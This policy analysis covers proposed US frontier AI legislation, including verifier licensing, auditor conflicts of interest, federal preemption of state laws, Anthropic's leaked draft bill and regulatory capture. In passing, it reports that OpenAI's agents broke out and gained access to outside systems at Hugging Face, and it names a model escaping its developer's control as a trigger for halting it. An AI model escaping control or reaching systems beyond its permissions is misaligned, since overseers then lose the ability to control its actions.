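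The protection has limits. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a nineteen-day shutdown could still end before a judge looked at it. The government could also give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign rival, and argue that the restriction did not apply.

This power, like the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was probably far below the bill's threshold anyway.

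### The theory of regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private regulators comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would almost certainly count as a very large developer. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

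Private regulators could pay the salaries that AI experts expect, which the EU's AI Office struggles to do. Competition would also give them a reason to develop better and cheaper tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that rules fixed in law can't keep up with AI but competing verifiers can.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier applying for a licence would submit a plan for testing developers' safety practices. Once hired, it would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

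The verifier would examine how developers use models internally as well as the models they release, which is important after the break-ins of 2026. But the bill itself does not require developers to make corrections, though the under secretary's regulations might.

The verifier applies a weak standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass. It would still pass if the developer refused to spend $50 million on safeguards that would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

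Catastrophic risk is also a difficult case for the theory, because governments can count car crashes but may never see the disaster a verifier is supposed to prevent. Suppose a careful verifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. There is a 95% chance that none of them causes a disaster that year. If a careless verifier has five clients with a 5% chance each, there is still a 77% chance that none of them does. The under secretary would therefore have to judge verifiers mostly by near misses and the quality of their tests.

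California lawmakers have worked on two related bills. The 2025 version of SB 813 would give developers a defence against some lawsuits if they obtained voluntary certification from approved private bodies, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires verification. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

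### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

As with the Illinois audits, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Only a few companies would count as very large developers, so a verifier might have two or three clients and could lose half its income by offending one.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

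Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. Independent teams took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants), and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

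The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this system:

| Change in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | No. Developers choose their own |
| A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee | No. Developers pay, though a compliance auditor's fee may not depend on its findings |
| Independent teams repeated some measurements at random | Partly. The under secretary may order another assessment, but no regular checks are required |
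| In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports | No. Verifiers can lose their licence for poor work |

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. But another team could repeat many of a verifier's individual tests, such as checking whether a model helps with a dangerous biology task.

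Random assignment would conflict with the theory of regulatory markets, since developers would no longer choose between verifiers. A good compromise would be for the government to assign verifiers and give more work to those whose results held up when others repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of trying to please developers.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms would take the job without such protection if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason to be careful, and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to make up for that.

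Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. A faulty reading from one sensor could cause the 737 MAX's flight-control software to push the plane's nose down, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the certification employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

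The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least be outside the company and have a right to see its unredacted records. But the government would still need its own experts to judge the verifiers' methods. The bill sets no budget for these experts, and the fees it charges developers cover only the cost of registration.

### Attempts to override state law

Congress has found it harder to agree on preemption, where federal law overrides state law, than on audits. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. House Republicans later failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *State-level AI regulations*.

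President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order cannot block state laws by itself. The order seems consistent with this, since it relies on lawsuits and funding to pressure the states.

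The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The article also reported that a group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

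The FRONTIER Act's override was narrower but had no end date. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition could probably continue. The consumer group Public Knowledge dropped its main objection after this change and backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

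The bill could have left a year-long gap in enforcement, because the override had no delayed start but developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the president had signed it on 1 March 2027, California and New York might have been unable to enforce their own framework rules until the federal ones applied in March 2028. Existing state laws might have survived because of the word "new", but Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

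On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different approach, called floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that under this approach, federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The revised bill would also cover more incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

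### Whether the country needs one rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also worries that small businesses will leave states where compliance is too difficult.

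These are reasonable concerns about AI laws in general, but they apply less to frontier safety laws. The three state laws are very similar, and a developer can comply with all their reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations.

CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out, and covers far more than frontier laws, so it provides little evidence about the cost of letting Illinois require an audit.

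Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, argues that states can test different approaches before Congress chooses one, but he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, also favours a national minimum that states can exceed, so the idea has support in both parties.

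Another risk of a permanent override is that if the federal government had little interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue developers under federal law. But if the US attorney general brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, even if the federal government pursued its own half-heartedly.

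A federal floor would avoid much of this risk, but courts would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, while the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million a day, so New York's law is stricter for a repeat violation that lasts one day but weaker for one that lasts a month. Congress could avoid many such disputes by letting states add any duty that a developer can follow without breaking federal law.

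### A duty of care and the next Congress

In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed another approach. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

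A duty of care could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test. Under such a duty, a developer that refused to spend $50 million to prevent $5 billion of expected harm would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps, even if its model's benefits outweighed the risk. However, the duty would have the same problem as SB 1047, because nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable. Asking developers for proof in advance would at least let officials act before anyone was hurt.

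*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators seemed close to introducing a bill on 10 September, but that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards and independent audits before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, which they then did.

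None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Like the American AI Security Act, it will have to start again if it does not pass by early January.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so President Trump might well veto a bill that let states go further. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican members of the House.

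## Company influence and regulatory capture

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic privately showed lawmakers a bill of its own. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and people who usually want more regulation soon accused the company of protecting itself. Legislators have good reason to listen to developers, who know more than anyone else about their models, but doing so risks regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation to its own benefit.

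### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill grew out of a policy paper, the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft has the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

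Anthropic's proposed bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

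The power to stop a model is narrow. All of these conditions would have to hold:

1. There is a foreseeable risk that the model will soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the judge agrees.

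No other federal agency could suspend a model. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047, says the department would also have to show that no alternative would prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. His comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. A judge might well refuse to call a 1% chance of catastrophe imminent, even if the catastrophe would kill millions.

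Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it deals with these subjects. Calvin also reads the draft as preventing states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. This could matter soon because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

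The table compares the draft with Anthropic's earlier framework and the original FRONTIER Act.

| | June framework | Draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Several options, including an agency that must go to court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Control over outside evaluators | Suggests licences, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | The government licenses verifiers |
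| State frontier laws | Override only if federal law at least matches the framework's strongest measures | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Bars new duties in the same areas |

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that the draft is weaker than the framework and so fails Anthropic's own test for overriding state law. This criticism seems right, at least for the leaked version.

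The draft is at least as strong in some respects. It would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and it would require developers to report when a model breaks out and gains access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he considered it weaker overall, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write further rules and makes it harder to stop a model in an emergency.

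Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised clearer protection for state law, including state rules on evaluators and on developers' ability to shut models down. He also said the draft did not change export controls. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspensions by other agencies, so it is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5.

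### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. A government can give an industry subsidies, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products or keep out new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not let any new company start a major airline since 1938.

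The theory depends on how costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule would bring five companies $200 million each and cost 300 million people a little over $3 each. Each company would be willing to spend millions lobbying for the rule, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $3. The companies could win even if the rule did more harm than good.

In September, after several AI executives called for a slower pace, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Industries have often asked for regulation, but usually because they expected to survive it better than their competitors.

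*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. However, Stigler's theory assumes that the public pays little attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Companies will find it harder to defeat a popular bill outright, but they could still influence technical details that few voters will read, such as the definition of "imminent".

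People use "regulatory capture" to mean at least three things. Companies may seek rules that burden their rivals, weaken rules that burden themselves, or become the government's main source of staff and knowledge. A company can do one of these without the others, and proving each one requires different evidence.

### Rules that burden rivals

To show that a company wants to burden its rivals, a critic would need evidence that the company supports rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company, and preferably that this is why it supports them. Anthropic is an obvious suspect because it already documents its tests and safeguards, so a law that requires everyone to do this costs it little. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the law would create a level playing field where disclosure was mandatory.

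But a company that sincerely feared a race to cut corners would say the same thing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team can gain from a rule that binds them all. Anthropic's conduct in 2025 is slightly better evidence of its motives. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company lobbied Congress not to block state AI laws, which irritated the White House. Those laws would have applied to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

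A rule can also help large companies even if nobody intended it to. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the GDPR, websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than large ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, though most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018. Critics of frontier AI laws fear a similar effect, and often say the laws will crush start-ups.

The thresholds mostly prevent this. Under the June framework, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, no matter how much computation it used. Anthropic did not invent this kind of exemption. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also had a $500 million revenue threshold, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

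Medium-sized challengers have the most to lose. If compliance costs $50 million a year, as assumed earlier, it takes 10% of revenue from a developer that has just reached $500 million, but less than 0.1% from one with $65 billion. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by phasing in the duties or having the government pay for some of the testing.

The framework's spending test would cover a new laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money before it has anything to sell. This would close the FRONTIER Act's loophole for such laboratories, but it would also burden well-funded newcomers that could threaten Anthropic. Someone could therefore write this clause either to improve safety or to protect Anthropic from competition, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

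Requiring approval before release is a more serious barrier to entry than requiring disclosure. Suppose a new laboratory spends $3 million a day and cannot earn anything until officials approve its first model. A 60-day review would cost it $180 million. An established developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited. It would probably also know the officials and understand what their tests measure.

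Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also let them release dangerous models. A better approach would be a quick review for any model clearly less capable than those already on sale. Most newcomers would qualify, but one with a record-breaking model would wait as long as any other company.

Altman proposed licences when OpenAI was the clear leader but later turned against requiring approval, which is a little puzzling if approval protects incumbents. Perhaps he decided that delay would hurt OpenAI more than weaker competition would help it. His reversal counts against the idea that the largest developers are all pushing for licensing, though licences could still harm newcomers.

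### Rules that companies weaken

There is much better evidence that companies weaken rules that would apply to them. The best way to find it is to compare a bill before and after lobbying, or a company's public position with what it asks for in private.

Anthropic's draft is useful evidence because the public can compare it with the June framework. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) treats the draft as a sign that business interests won. Bullock suggests, more sympathetically, that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they distrusted the executive branch. Anthropic had reason to distrust it, since the Pentagon had banned the company in February and the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline in June. But that distrust does not explain why the draft fails to require licences for evaluators or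 why it would override state law.

The history of state bills also suggests industry influence. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. California's legislature weakened SB 1047 in ways Anthropic had suggested, and New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90%. Legislators may have made some of these choices on the merits, because rules that match existing practice are also easier to write and enforce.

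OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, but on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. A company gives up little by supporting a duty that nobody knows how to enforce. OpenAI may still be sincere, which can be judged by whether it supports deadlines, minimum tests and large fines once Congress puts them in a bill.

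Lobbying disclosures reveal little about what companies want from lawmakers. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, but American disclosure forms do not require a company to say which side of a bill it is on or to attach the text it shows to lawmakers. The public learned what Anthropic wanted only because somebody leaked the draft.

Even the text does not prove that Anthropic influenced the bill. In mid-September, senators were already discussing a bill that would involve federal courts in blocking unsafe models and override some state laws, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic last edited its draft on 29 September, so it may have copied these ideas from the senators in the hope of getting a bill passed, or it may have given them the ideas earlier.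 Newsquawk's *US senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* reports a claim by unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic put the Senate deal on hold. If so, Anthropic had considerable power over the bill, but the claim does not show whether it wanted a stronger or weaker one.

The clearest case of a company getting its way concerns chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The decision relaxed an export control, not a safety mandate, but it shows how much access a single executive can have.

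### Dependence on companies for staff and knowledge

Regulators can also become dependent on the companies they oversee without anyone asking for a favour. One sign would be officials who regularly move between the agency and those companies, and then make decisions that benefit the companies. Another would be an agency that cannot check what developers tell it.

Some officials have moved from government to AI companies. By May 2025, Anthropic had hired the former Biden administration officials Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and it also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Kelly had led the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. These moves do not show that anyone did Anthropic a favour while in government. Anthropic also gained little goodwill from the next administration, whose White House officials complained about the hires.

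Governments' dependence on companies for information is easier to demonstrate. Australia learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI, and the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would rely heavily on an evaluator chosen by the developer. Officials with no other source of information may adopt a company's view of the risks even if nobody pressures them to.

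For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts were mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

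Interviews like these can show how influence might work, but they can't measure how often it succeeds. The experts were also describing the politics of 2024, before the break-ins and the midterm elections. Still, the interviews make it harder to treat capture purely as an argument against regulation.

### Industry influence against mandates

Opponents of mandates often cite capture as a reason to have no rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to argue against a central government regulator, and notes that capture need not involve corruption. It also observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep out competitors.

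But a company can also benefit from having no rules. Suppose a law would cost a developer $300 million a year in safety work and delays. The developer would profit from spending $50 million to defeat it, even if the law would prevent billions of dollars in harm to other people. Stigler's reasoning about concentrated benefits applies to this case too.

Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Meta put $65 million into its own election effort and later withdrew $25 million, according to a news report that Mowshowitz quotes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. These figures are commitments and donations, not total campaign spending, but most of the known company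 money was for opposing strict rules.

Opponents' influence also goes beyond elections. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year of efforts to disrupt executive orders, override state laws and stall a federal framework. Kleinman blames a handful of Silicon Valley executives for the push against state laws in an opinion article, *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

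Industry spending has not always succeeded. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, and Illinois passed its audit requirement. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. The industry seems to have had more success weakening frontier AI laws than stopping them.

A company's support for a bill is therefore poor evidence that the bill is bad, and its opposition is poor evidence that the bill is good. Legislators would learn more by asking who would pay for each clause and whether outsiders could check that companies complied.

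### Ways to limit capture

Anthropic's June framework proposes several safeguards that its draft bill left out or left unsettled. Evaluators could be required to wait before taking a job with a developer they had reviewed. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly. The government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highest-rated ones to developers, which would resemble the system that worked in Gujarat.

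If developers paid evaluators through a common fund, no single developer could punish an honest evaluator by cutting off its money. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller fund, so Congress should set their contributions in law. Few people have the skills to be evaluators, and a long waiting period before they could work for developers might deter many of them from taking the job.

Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by employing their own experts. The framework allows for a government agency to eventually replace private evaluators, but the EU has struggled to match industry salaries, which shows how hard that would be. A law could require developers to help fund these experts, while the legislature sets the experts' salaries and developers have no say in whom the agency hires.

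Limiting officials' discretion involves a harder trade-off. One option in the framework would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. This would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. But if the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists had found, the agency could do nothing. Letting the agency act on its own evidence, subject to quick review by a judge, would be safer.

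If federal law overrides state law, regulatory capture becomes more rewarding, because a company needs to win only in Washington. Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter rules would reduce the reward, because companies would also have to win in California, New York and Illinois.

The simplest remedy is to require companies to publish any draft legislation they give to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Politico published Anthropic's draft on a Friday and that by the following Tuesday the company had said it would revise it. Lobbyists could avoid the requirement by making their suggestions in conversation, but legislators and their staff would then have to write the text themselves.
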